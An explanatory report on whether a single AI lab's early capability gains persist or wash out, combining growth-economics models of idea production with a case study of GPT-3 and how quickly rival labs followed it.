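# Whether one AI developer's acceleration of AI progress lasts or washes out

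## What it means for an acceleration to last

A handful of companies, known as labs, train the most capable AI systems and compete to be first with each new ability. Occasionally one lab develops an ability well before the rest, such as writing working software. That lab has sped up AI progress in at least a narrow sense, because the world has the ability sooner than it otherwise would. It is much less clear whether the early arrival brings forward everything that comes after it, or whether its effect fades while the rest of the field moves at a pace set by chips, money and other people's research. Anyone judging whether a lab adds to the dangers of AI needs some view on this.

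Suppose a lab releases a model in January, and without that release the first comparable model from anyone else would have come out in July. Some years later, a far more capable system appears that can do the work of a whole research team. How much earlier does that system arrive because of the January release?

The *counterfactual path* is the course AI capabilities would have taken had the lab not acted as it did. The *initial gain* is how many months earlier a capability arrives than on that path, measured when it arrives; here it is six. The *threshold date* is when AI first reaches some later, more consequential level, in this case the level of the research team. The *persistence fraction* is the number of months by which the threshold date moves earlier, divided by the initial gain. If the research-team system would have come in December but comes in June of the same year, the fraction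 is 6/6, or 1. If it comes in October, it is only two months early and the fraction is 2/6, or a third. If it comes the previous December, it is twelve months early and the fraction is 12/6, or 2.

The fraction always goes with a particular threshold. The same six months could survive whole until a threshold two years off and be gone by one ten years off. The denominator is also an estimate. If the rival would really have released its model in March, the initial gain was two months, and the same two months at the threshold now count as full persistence. (Nothing in the arithmetic rules out a negative number, either. An early release that led to an accident and a long regulatory freeze could push the threshold date back.)

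*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) uses "persistence" differently from this report, to mean how long some feature of the world lasts. It uses "contingency" for the share of that duration which a given event brought about. A capability that arrives six months early and then stays in use for fifty years has a persistence of fifty years and a contingency of one per cent. The persistence fraction is closer to contingency, since it too depends on what would have happened anyway.

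Suppose a model comes out in January instead of July. The whole path of progress may move earlier, with everyone starting work on the next model from the higher level and finishing it six months sooner, and the same for each model after that. Or the path may return to trend as the initial gain shrinks towards zero, which is called *washing out*. This could happen if the next big step needs a data centre whose opening date is fixed regardless of the January release. Researchers who are six months ahead would have to wait for it, and by opening day they would be about where they would have been anyway. An *overhang*, meaning unused potential such as idle chips or untried methods, also tends to shrink the gain. Without the January release, that potential would have kept building up, and progress after July would have been faster. The gain may also grow, because better AI speeds up the research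 that produces still better AI (*research feedback*), so a lab with a six-month start might do six months of unusually productive work.

### The inputs that set the trend

Computation is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model and running it. These operations run on specialised chips. Chip factories and power supplies take years to build, so a lab that wants more chips this quarter mostly has to outbid other buyers. The *supply elasticity* of a good is the percentage by which its supply rises when its price rises by one per cent. With an elasticity of 0.2, a ten per cent rise in the price of AI chips increases their supply by about two per cent. A low elasticity makes an acceleration more likely to wash out, because extra demand then mainly moves chips from one buyer to another.

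*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in algorithms, the methods for turning computation into capability, so that the same capability takes less computation. One lab's use of a method doesn't stop another lab from using it, as it would with a chip, so an early discovery can help the whole field once it spreads. But some methods only help at a scale of computation that nobody can yet afford, and finding one of those early speeds up progress less than it seems to.

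Investment pays for chips and salaries, and it responds to results, so it is the most likely way that one impressive product could change the trend itself. But it is hard to tell new money from money that would have gone to a competitor.

Skilled people take years to train, so over a few months hiring mostly moves experienced researchers from one lab to another. Over five years, an exciting result may enlarge the field by drawing in students and physicists who would otherwise have done something else.

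### A lost lead and a lost gain

A *lead* is how far one lab is ahead of its rivals, and it is easy to see. A lab can lose its lead and still have made a lasting difference, though people often treat the loss as proof that it didn't.

In the January example, a rival that would have reached the same level in July studies the new model, copies the method and matches it in April. The first lab's lead is gone after three months, but the rival is still three months ahead of its original schedule. If both labs build on what they have, later systems may well come earlier too.

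If the rival instead ignores the release and carries on with its own programme, it arrives in July, as it would have done without the release. The lead lasts twice as long, but the rival gains nothing from the release. If the first lab spent those six months selling its model instead of building the next one, the field in July is where it would have been anyway, and the gain has washed out. In this case the slower *catch-up* (rivals reaching the leader's level, by copying or by independent work) goes with the smaller lasting effect, so we cannot conclude from fast catch-up alone that a gain washed out.

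When rivals catch up quickly through *independent* work, the lab's initial gain was probably small. If three rivals were weeks from developing the same capability, for example, the lab brought it forward by weeks.

A lasting lead is also weak evidence of a lasting acceleration. A lab can stay six months ahead of its rivals for years partly because it hired the people who would have advanced its rivals' work. Compared with the counterfactual path, where those people made progress elsewhere, the field as a whole might be only one month ahead, or not ahead at all.

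### Advancements and speed-ups

The verb "accelerate" hides a further ambiguity. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, separates two ways of changing the course of progress. An *advancement* shifts the whole future curve earlier by a fixed amount of time. A *speed-up* makes progress run faster by a constant factor, which squeezes the curve horizontally. His example of a speed-up is a way of organising society that achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. (Ord's curve tracks the value of humanity's situation at each moment. AI capability is a different quantity, and his conclusions about value don't transfer to it automatically, but the geometry does.)

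An advancement of six months brings every later milestone forward by six months. A ten per cent speed-up brings a milestone five years away forward by about five and a half months, and one ten years away by about eleven. An advancement therefore has a persistence fraction of 1 at any threshold, while the effect of a speed-up keeps growing with distance. A gain that washes out is neither an advancement nor a speed-up, since both of Ord's categories are lasting changes. In his forum summary of the chapter, also called *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord says that people who talk about speed-ups often conflate the two and mostly mean advancements.

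Many apparent speed-ups are really advancements, Ord argues, because a change that makes progress faster was often going to happen anyway, and whoever makes it happen now has only moved its date. He thinks this is probably true of the agricultural revolution, which began independently in at least five parts of the world. The phonetic alphabet, which arose only once, might be an exception. Suppose an AI lab discovers a training method that doubles the pace of progress, and someone else would have discovered it six months later. For those six months, the field moves twice as fast as it otherwise would have. After that, the pace is the same as it would have been without the lab's discovery, and every later milestone comes three months early. The effect lasts, but it is far smaller than "doubled the pace of AI" suggests.

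William MacAskill, commenting on the forum summary, found it hard to see what action could speed up the entire future. He argued that growth must eventually reach a plateau or a hard limit, at which point an apparent speed-up turns out to be an advancement. Ord agreed that speed-ups are not a promising aim, though he knew of no decisive argument against them. Over the few years that matter for most AI forecasts, a limit on electricity or chips could have the same effect as MacAskill's plateau.

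In the 2024 essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord argues that a temporary burst of faster progress should leave civilisation with a lasting head start, such as a year. He states that this assumes every kind of progress advances together. If only some areas advanced, the others might hold them back. This qualification matters more for the present question than the main claim does, because a lab only ever advances some things, such as a method or a product, while chip factories and power stations are still built on their own schedules.

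A reply under the forum summary, evidently Ord's, does however grant that there is "a plausible case that advancing AI roughly advances everything". If AI systems come to do much of the work in chip design and construction planning, those schedules might move earlier too. But the reply is about advancing AI as a whole, and it is disputed whether a single lab's early release does even that.

Katja Grace (2020), of the research group AI Impacts, describes a jump in the height of human structures that nobody surpassed for nearly four thousand years. The tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to go from five metres to thirteen, and then the Egyptian pyramids reached 146.5 metres within about a century. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures such jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, and counts ten robust ones worth more than a century each, plus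 53 that were smaller or less certain. This unit looks like the one used for the initial gain, but it compares an event with an extrapolation from the past, whereas the initial gain compares the event with what other people were about to do.

### The evidence to look for

Nobody can observe how AI would have progressed without the developer's acceleration, so the evidence is indirect. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews research on how often scientists and inventors duplicate one another's work. The rates are lower than famous cases such as calculus and the telephone would suggest. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. In structural biology, where a confidential database records finished work before publication, separate teams had independently worked on about 2.9 per cent of proteins.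 Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing a given idea is two to three per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent.

Those figures cover all ideas, most of them minor. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, by Lemley, finds that independent teams invented almost all of the significant technologies it examines at nearly the same time. This is reasonably consistent with Clancy's figures, because he also finds that problems people recognise as important draw many more competitors. If, for illustration, others had a ten per cent chance each year of finding such an idea, the chance that none of them would find it within twenty years drops to 12 per cent. On his account, ideas depend most on their original discoverer when their importance becomes clear only afterwards.

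"Someone else would have done it in six months" is a strong claim by this standard. If the chance of a rival succeeding is constant over time, an average wait of six months implies roughly an 86 per cent chance that one succeeds within a year. Frontier AI may be that crowded, but a number so far above Clancy's needs evidence, such as a named competitor with a project already under way. It also matters whether that competitor believed in the idea or had considered and rejected it.

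The next step is to establish how long the other developers took, and their start dates matter as much as their finish dates. A rival that started a year before the release and finished three months after it was mostly doing its own work. If it instead started the week after the release and finished in three months, it was following, and its speed is very weak evidence of when it would have finished alone.

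Copying is harder to establish. Clancy points out that once a discovery is public, the people best able to make it independently tend to hear of it and stop trying, so we never see whether they would have succeeded. Historians of science have had to rely on periods when researchers were cut off from each other. During the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and the two sides' research topics became less similar each year. When the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on the kind of problem that had stumped him for twenty years. AI labs aren't isolated in this way, so the nearest substitute is papers and prototypes that predate a release, which are evidence of independence. A follower that trains on the leader's outputs or hires its staff is copying. An intermediate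 case is a rival that learns only that the thing can be done, which may be enough to persuade its managers to fund an attempt.

The last check is whether total AI investment, chip production and research changed. They may not have because of *replacement*, in which other labs take up the staff, money, chips or customers that a lab would otherwise have used. If investors would have given the same ten billion dollars to a competitor, the lab that received it added nothing to the total, however much it built. A rise in the total after a release is better evidence of a lasting effect, provided the rise had not already begun. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post about measurements by the AI evaluation group METR, puts the start of a faster trend in AI capabilities around February or March 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first model with built-in step-by-step reasoning and an obvious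 candidate for the cause, did not come out until that September. Its release therefore could not have started the trend, though unpublished work inside the labs might have.

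## Three models of what happens to a six-month gain

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, started an unusually concrete argument about whether gains last. It responded to researchers who thought it mattered little if their work advanced AI, because others would soon have done the same thing. The paper drew AI capability as an exponential curve, and drew a second curve slightly above it to show the effect of a small early push. The second curve reached the red line marking the first lethal AI system much sooner. The paper concluded that a slight increase in progress now can bring catastrophe significantly closer.

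In the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, several readers replied, in effect, that exponential growth depends only on the current level, not on how it was reached. Suppose capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 41 per cent overnight. That much growth would otherwise have taken six months, so the field is now six months ahead. It goes on doubling every year, so it reaches every later level six months early. If capability is C₀e^(kt) and the discovery multiplies it by m, each later level arrives ln(m)/k sooner, whatever the level. The curves with and without the discovery stay six months apart, even though the capability gap between them keeps widening and after ten years is about a thousand times as large as at the start.

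The push in Conjecture's drawing was therefore much larger than it looked. One critic, apparently Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who had worked at Google's lab DeepMind, estimated it at a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. Another commenter reasoned that if a jump brings artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) in ten years instead of fifteen, it was worth five years of progress on the day it happened.

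Conjecture answered that the graph was only meant to show that effects compound. In its example, a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which compounds at 20 per cent a year, so the total ten years later is higher by far more than $2 billion. That is true, as the extra grows to about $12 billion. But if the field as a whole starts with $20 billion and grows at the same rate, the discovery adds ten per cent both at the start and ten years later, which is a little over six months of growth each time.

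The argument holds for any curve, exponential or not, on which the speed of progress depends only on the level the field has already reached. A field that jumps ahead travels the rest of the same curve early. One commenter wondered whether Conjecture's claim might hold on a hyperbolic curve, where the percentage growth rate itself rises with the level. Measured in months, it doesn't, because the field still climbs the same steepening curve six months early. All such models give a persistence fraction of exactly 1. For the fraction to fall below 1, part of the process has to follow a calendar schedule regardless of how good AI has become.

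Paul Christiano, the safety researcher whose views Conjecture was mainly criticising, thought that a good deal of the gain lasts. He called it "a very plausible view" that making AI look a year better now moves overall timelines by half a year. Investors increase their spending gradually, chips improve over time, newcomers need training, and companies have to turn models into products. All of this goes faster when AI looks more impressive, but the gain is less than a year because each process also takes time of its own. An investor who is impressed a year early may sign a contract a year early and still find that the chip factory has no free capacity any sooner than it otherwise would have. By the time the threshold is near, the methods might be a year ahead and the chips, money and people only a few months ahead, so the threshold date moves by an amount in between.

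Christiano doesn't derive the figure of one half. Another comment, apparently also his, puts capabilities research at less than 30 per cent of everything that shortens timelines. As a rough calculation, if research counts for 30 per cent and is a full year ahead, everything else would have to be about three and a half months ahead for the weighted average to be six months. That is a modest assumption, though both inputs are guesses.

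He also imagines a much larger push. Had someone built GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, in 2010, he thinks the world might have reached the AI of early 2023 by about 2018. A ten-year gain would have shrunk to five years over what was, on the real path, less than three years of progress. Researchers would already have found the easy improvements and would already have been doing larger training runs, so further scaling would have been slower. (Christiano was mostly interested in whether a year later on is worth more than a year now, which is a separate matter.)

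### Expiry

A gain can end because a rival would have had the same idea T months later. After that, only the follow-on work that people began early remains.

Suppose a lab finds a training method in January and T is six months. The next model needs three months of experiments with the method, then a training run in a new data centre. The experiments end in April, rather than in October as they would have if the rival had found the method in July.

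- If the data centre is already open, the run starts in April instead of October, and all six months survive.
- If it opens in July, the run starts in July instead of October, and three months survive.
- If it opens the following January, the run starts on the same day either way, and nothing survives.

A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* describes, as an extreme case, a button that makes several years of research happen instantly and then halts all research for the same number of years, after which it resumes on its old track. Pressing the button leaves every date after the halt unchanged. A real discovery works like the button only if someone was almost certain to make it anyway, nobody invests sooner because of an impressive demonstration, and people learn nothing extra from having longer to use the better system. It also can't be the last piece needed for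 AGI, because then AGI would arrive T months early, before the gain could wash out. The commenter thought that people can rarely be sure all these conditions hold. I think the doubt about investment is the most serious, since demonstrations are a large part of how labs raise money.

Much of the exchange is about the size of T. Christiano had argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, was something others would have done anyway as it became more useful. Conjecture replied that few researchers worked at the frontier and that they had felt little market pressure before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, so even an obvious idea could go unused for a long time. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. On Conjecture's account, a small circle around the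 text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and the delay slowed progress drastically. According to a reply, apparently Christiano's, the technique caught on at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it, so the delay had almost no effect on timelines. If so, publishing it earlier would have had a long T but hardly any initial gain.

Conjecture also doubted that the rest of the field was heading in the same direction. It thought that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had fixed attention on scaling up one large general model, and that without them AI might have developed from smaller, more specialised systems. If so, there is no T to estimate, because the field would not have been on its way to the same result. None of the three models can represent this, since they all assume that progress goes in a single direction.

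### Decay

Expiry suits a single identifiable idea, but much of research consists of many small improvements that build up. Economists have a standard equation for this, which Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses for the stock of ideas in a whole economy. Applied by analogy to AI, it reads:

growth rate of A = θ R^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of AI algorithms, measured so that doubling A halves the computation needed for a given capability. R is research input, such as researchers and the chips they use for experiments, and it grows at rate n. θ is a constant that fixes the units. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. At λ = 0.5, quadrupling research input only doubles the pace of progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, doubling A halves the percentage improvement per year from the same research input.

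Growth is steady when rising research input exactly offsets the increasing difficulty. R^λ grows at rate λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at rate βg, where g is the growth rate of A. Setting these rates equal gives g = λn/β. Economists call this growth "semi-endogenous" because research produces it, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows.

Now suppose a discovery puts A above the counterfactual path by a small proportion x.

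1. Because A is higher, the term A^(−β) is lower by a proportion of about βx.
2. The growth rate is therefore lower by βgx.
3. The proportion x shrinks at rate βg, which equals λn.
4. The gain in months is x divided by g. Since g is constant, the gain also shrinks at rate λn, and its half-life is ln2/(λn).

The half-life of the gain is the doubling time of R divided by λ. If R doubles every year and λ is 0.5, the half-life is two years, so a six-month gain shrinks to three months after two years, one and a half months after four, and about six days after ten. These values of λ and n are illustrative, as are those in the rest of this section up to the published estimates.

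With β = 1, a six-month gain lifts A from 100 to about 119. Two years later A is 219 instead of 200, and four years later it is 419 instead of 400. The discovery still adds 19 points, but by then the field has more researchers and chips and can produce 19 points much faster, so the discovery saves less time.

AI capability also depends on the computation used in training, so a six-month gain in algorithms is a smaller gain in overall progress. In the example, A doubles every two years. If training computation doubles every year, six months of algorithmic progress is worth only two months of overall progress. Those two months then decay at the same rate.

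A lab can also push on R, and if the increase is permanent, the gain doesn't decay. Suppose a release permanently raises research input by ten per cent, while R keeps doubling every year. R then stays about seven weeks ahead of where it would have been, and eventually A does too. Jones calls this a level effect, because it raises the level of the path without changing its long-run growth rate, and he attributes more than 80 per cent of US growth in recent decades to level effects such as more schooling and a larger share of people doing research. The increase has to be permanent because investors who would have come a year later anyway only add to R for that year.

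If the decay model is right, the percentage rate of progress should slow just after a large advance. A commenter from AI Impacts on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* described an attempt to look for something similar in data on AI and other technologies. The group compared a world where the underlying trend depends only on time with one where advances arrive at random and add up. Large advances seemed to have no effect on the rate of progress afterwards, which favours lasting gains. The commenter called the work "super preliminary", with a small and probably incomplete dataset and no rigorous statistics, and still guessed that Christiano was right. The effect would also have been easy to miss, because a six-month jump should lower the growth rate by about 16 per cent if β = 1 and by only about 3 per cent if β = 0.2.

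### Feedback

So far research input has grown independently of AI quality. But better AI can raise it, for example by writing code for researchers or by earning revenue that pays for chips. The feedback model therefore makes research input, R, proportional to A^φ times outside contributions such as new graduates or factories, where A is the quality of the algorithms. With φ = 0 there is no feedback, and with φ = 1 doubling A doubles R.

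A small lead x in A now has two effects on growth. Ideas are harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by βgx as before. Research input is also higher by φx, which raises the growth rate by λφgx. The gain therefore changes at rate g(λφ − β), where g is still λn/β. It shrinks if λφ is less than β, stays the same if they are equal, and grows if λφ is greater. With λ = 0.5, β = 1 and total research input doubling every year, the results are:

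| φ | Change in the gain | Six months, four years later | Outside input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | halves every two years | 1.5 months | doubles every year |
| 1 | halves every four years | 3 months | doubles every two years |
| 2 | none | 6 months | constant |
| 3 | doubles every four years | 12 months | halves every two years |

The last column matters because n in the formula is the growth of *total* research input, including the part that better AI brings about. If R doubles every year whatever φ is, a higher φ means that less of the input growth comes from outside. At φ = 2, feedback accounts for all of it. At φ = 3, feedback would account for more than all of it, so outside input would have to be shrinking, which is hard to imagine in AI at present.

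If outside input instead grows at a fixed rate, the gain in months decays at λ times that rate, and φ makes no difference. As in the decay model, the discovery saves a fixed amount of outside effort, which takes less time to replace as outside effort grows. Stronger feedback makes the whole path steeper, with or without the discovery. This widens the difference in capability between the two paths on a given date, but doesn't by itself increase the time between when each path reaches a later milestone.

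This is relevant to predictions of an explosion in AI capabilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a feedback loop, which most technologies arguably have, from a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems alone keep speeding up progress without growth in human labour, training computation or other outside inputs. In the equation here, acceleration is self-sustaining when outside input is constant and λφ is greater than β. A six-month gain then stays a six-month gain, so the persistence fraction is 1, as it was for the hyperbolic curve in the Conjecture exchange.

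Amplification, a fraction above 1, is more likely to come from outside money. If a six-month gain leads investors to make research input, R, permanently 50 per cent larger than it would have been, and R doubles every year, the lasting effect is about seven months, even after the original six have decayed. A ten per cent increase gives the seven weeks mentioned above. Timing also matters, because the feedback formula assumes that R rises as soon as A does, but Christiano's investors and trainees take years to respond, and by then the gain may have shrunk.

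### Published estimates

The best-known estimates of β come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* compares the growth of research effort with the growth of its output across industries, products and firms. Computer chips are its clearest example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but doubling it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If ideas had not been getting harder to find, the extra researchers would have made progress much faster.

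Jones converts this into a β of about 0.2 for chips, and gives about 3 for the US economy as a whole and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. The range is thirtyfold, and even for chips, at the low end, research effort had to grow enormously. He suspects that official figures undercount research, because they mostly leave out work such as starting a firm, and says it is unclear how much foreign research to include.

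His review also gives a formula for how long a growth rate takes to return halfway to normal after a disturbance. For a small disturbance, this half-life reduces to ln2/(βg), the same as in the decay model. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year, so a small gain in chip technology would have a half-life of about ten years. For the US economy, with ideas growing at one per cent a year, it would be about 23 years. Both are far longer than the two years in the AI example, because research input in those fields took much longer than a year to double.

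The estimates assume λ = 1, which is hard to check because data from steady growth can only be used to estimate the ratio of β to λ. If λ is really 0.5, then β is 0.1 for chips and 1.5 for the economy, and both half-lives double. The ratio is also the value of φ at which feedback makes a gain permanent in the table's sense. It is 0.2 for chips and 3 for the economy, so research input would have to rise by 0.2 per cent and 3 per cent respectively for each one per cent improvement in the technology. If AI algorithms resemble chips, even weak feedback could account for most of the growth in research input, but if they resemble the wider economy, feedback would have to be very strong to do so.

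None of these figures is for AI algorithms. If AI research input doubles every year, the half-life of a gain is about three years when λ is 0.3 and one year when λ is 1, before any feedback. If input doubles every two years, these half-lives are twice as long. Total input doesn't show how much of its growth came from better AI, so the same doubling time is compatible with a gain that halves in two years and with one that never fades.

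## GPT-3: one lab's bet on scale, and how long others took to follow

On 28 May 2020 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-3, a language model. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. That was ten times as many as any earlier language model of the same type. Training took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Given a few examples, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions or add three-digit numbers without further training.

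Little of the method was new. Google had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, and OpenAI had already built two smaller models the same way. OpenAI was mostly betting that making the models larger would keep improving them. Four months before GPT-3, its researchers had published *scaling laws*, equations for how a model's prediction errors shrink as its parameters, data and computation grow. Many people still expected the returns to run out. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern admits to sharing the general surprise when they didn't.

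The journalist Karen Hao writes in her book on OpenAI that Dario Amodei, who co-led the GPT-3 team, pushed for the largest possible model. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand chips, and he wanted to use all of them at once, at a time when using a few dozen still counted as large-scale. Many colleagues doubted it would work.

GPT-3 was expensive for a research project but affordable for a large company. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a report from the think tank Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier estimates that the computation for the final training run cost $12 million, and thinks it 90 per cent likely that the true figure is between $5 million and $33 million. Including earlier experiments and failed attempts, his estimate is $49 million. Google and DeepMind could both have paid that. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier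 that Google clearly had the resources to train such a model before OpenAI did, but that it might not have been a priority.

GPT-3 didn't immediately persuade Google and Meta to follow OpenAI's bet on scale. According to Hao, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them two and a half years after GPT-3's release. Google did train a larger model than GPT-3 in the meantime, but it refused to reorganise around scale. Meta executives turned down researchers who asked for similar resources.

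### The followers

Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text piece by piece, uses its whole network on every input, and took at least 10²³ operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Computation is a rough proxy for ability because developers can waste it, so he also compared test results where he could. He found 13 such models up to September 2022, including GPT-3 itself. The dates below are his, and most of the training end dates are estimates.

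| Model | Developer | Training finished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | October 2019 | May 2020 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | June 2021 | August 2021 |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | April 2022 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 |

Rethink Priorities' headline figure for DeepMind's catch-up time is seven months, measured from GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training. But GPT-3 had probably existed since October 2019, which would put DeepMind 14 months behind OpenAI in having such a model. DeepMind did not announce Gopher until 19 months after GPT-3's publication. The South Korean company Naver was the first to announce a comparable model, a year after GPT-3's publication, but Cottier gives only even odds that it was as good as GPT-3.

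OPT-175B came 23 months after GPT-3 and was the first successful attempt to copy it deliberately. It was also the first model of this kind whose parameters outside researchers could obtain, by applying for them. It only just met Cottier's standard for a replication, because its average score across 14 tests was about 2 per cent worse than GPT-3's. In January 2023 he added a note that it was very likely significantly worse overall. An equivalent open model therefore took longer than 23 months.

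The biggest obstacle for most developers trying to replicate GPT-3 was the price of computation, which Cottier estimates at about 16 times the cost of salaries for an average project. The next biggest was a shortage of engineers who knew how to train one model across many chips. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, tried to replicate GPT-3 on chips that a cloud company provided for free, but by February 2022 it had reached only 20 billion parameters. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data, but they weren't convinced that such a model would be useful or that the benefits of scaling were predictable.

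The GPT-3 paper disclosed the model's design and training settings, but OpenAI did not release the code or parameters. EleutherAI copied the settings instead of searching for its own. Cottier gives two estimates of the time this saved, two weeks and a month. He thinks that not having the code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. Both groups also relied on Megatron-LM, free software for training large models from the chip designer Nvidia.

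DeepMind and Google needed little of that. In Cottier's view, the only thing they took from OpenAI that made much difference was the knowledge that a model of this size worked. OpenAI could have given them that knowledge even if it had withheld every training detail. He thinks publicity about GPT-3 sped followers up more than donated computation or free software did. Much of the publicity came from users, since OpenAI had deliberately made the paper dull. Searches for "GPT-3" stayed at one or two per cent of their eventual peak until 11 July 2020, then reached the peak within two weeks as early users posted examples of the model writing software.

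### How early GPT-3 was

Cottier's best guess is that, without the papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws, it would have taken another six months for anyone else to discover either one. His 90 per cent range is one to eighteen months.

To get there, he first asks when an observer in early 2020 would have expected a model of GPT-3's size, and answers in three ways:

- The average growth of training computation points to June 2022, 25 months after the real date.
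- Leading models often used ten times the average. Allowing for that gives July 2020, a delay of two months.
- A researcher at another lab thought that GPT-3 had pushed others in this direction about a year early, which gives 12 months.

With weights of 30, 50 and 20 per cent, the average is 11 months. He cuts this to six months, partly because Turc found GPT-3 impressive but not surprising, and partly because interest in language models had been growing since 2018. The 11-month average is mainly a compromise between "almost at once" and "two years later", so the wide range is more informative than the average.

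The direct evidence about rivals is mixed. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind began work on scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, and that GPT-3 then gave the project an organisational push. But Irving had come from OpenAI, and Hao reports that he brought a memo with him arguing for exactly this approach. DeepMind, the best candidate for an independent discoverer, had therefore got part of its conviction from OpenAI.

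Nobody else seems to have been close to publishing a similar model. Cottier argues that a team beaten to the result would probably have improved its model a little and announced it within six months, but no such announcement came. Despite its resources, Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, which suggests it changed its mind after seeing the result.

Some critics of OpenAI guess that its existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. They point to Google's caution and to Chinese investors' reluctance to fund such an expensive technology before anyone had shown a use for it. This is a larger claim than Cottier's because it covers the effect of everything the lab did over several years, so both could be right.

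### Training computation before and after 2020

If GPT-3 had led developers to scale up faster, the computation used to train AI models should have grown faster afterwards. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that training computation has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. For the largest models of all kinds, it puts the growth since 2018 at about fourfold a year. Training computation for language models as a group grew faster, by up to ninefold a year, but growth for the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year after they caught up with the rest of AI around mid-2020.

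Growth in training compute did not speed up after GPT-3, and for the largest language models it slowed, although Epoch AI cannot rule out some acceleration in the overall trend. GPT-3 appeared at about the time language models caught up with other kinds of AI in training compute. On this reading, OpenAI used up an overhang of available chips and money that language researchers had not yet drawn on.

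An unchanged slope doesn't show whether GPT-3's head start lasted, because a head start doesn't make the curve steeper. A better test is whether later models stayed ahead of the old trend. In the data Cottier used, the average language model's training computation was growing about 6.3-fold a year before GPT-3. At that rate, it would have reached GPT-3's level in October 2021, 17 months after GPT-3 actually appeared. The same trend reaches 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's figure for xAI's Grok 4, around October 2025. xAI released Grok 4 that July, three or four months ahead of the trend. By this crude measure, about four-fifths of the head start had gone after five years.

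The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the old trend would have continued without GPT-3. That trend was steep because language models were catching up, and without GPT-3's example, developers might have lost interest before the models had caught up. In that case, the calculation underestimates how far ahead language models are of where they would otherwise have been.

### Waiting for cheaper chips

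A similar disagreement runs through forum debates about OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, labs whose founders or early staff worried about the dangers of AI. Their defenders argue that without them, someone less careful would have scaled up language models later, with much better chips, and progress would have been more abrupt. Critics reply that powerful AI would still have taken longer to arrive, and that chips would have been worse without these labs because Nvidia and its suppliers expanded in response to the race that language models set off. Some defenders accept the point about chips but still prefer an earlier start, because they think it slows the final stretch even though it brings the dates forward. Anyone who believes an earlier start has both effects believes in a persistence fraction between 0 and 1.

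Cottier estimates that OPT-175B's final training run cost $1.7 million, about a seventh of GPT-3's. The main reason was a newer Nvidia chip, the A100, which was up to six times as efficient for this work as the one OpenAI had used. Nvidia announced the A100 in the same month as the GPT-3 paper, so GPT-3 can't have led to the chip's development.

Methods improved as well. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that eight-month rate, the computation needed falls by a further factor of eight over two years.

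Suppose nobody had trained a model like GPT-3 until May 2022, when a developer spent the same $12 million on one. In reality, computation grew fivefold a year and methods improved 2.8-fold a year, for combined progress of about fourteenfold a year.

1. If methods had improved on schedule without GPT-3, the late developer gets 7 × 8 = 56 times as much for its money. The real path takes about 18 months to progress that far, so the two-year delay has shrunk to six months, a fraction of about 0.25.
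2. If methods had not improved at all without GPT-3, the late developer gets only the factor of seven, worth about nine months. It is still 15 months behind, a fraction of about 0.6.

Neither extreme is likely. Researchers had been improving language models for years before GPT-3, but some of the later efficiency gains came from labs that GPT-3 had encouraged. For example, DeepMind's revised scaling laws of 2022 cut the computation needed for a GPT-3 equivalent by two-thirds, according to Cottier's estimate.

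The calculation also assumes a fixed budget of $12 million. A richer company might have spent more on a late first attempt and so closed more of the gap. Epoch AI attributes about 40 per cent of the growth in training computation to the use of more chips, which depends on someone's willingness to pay for them.

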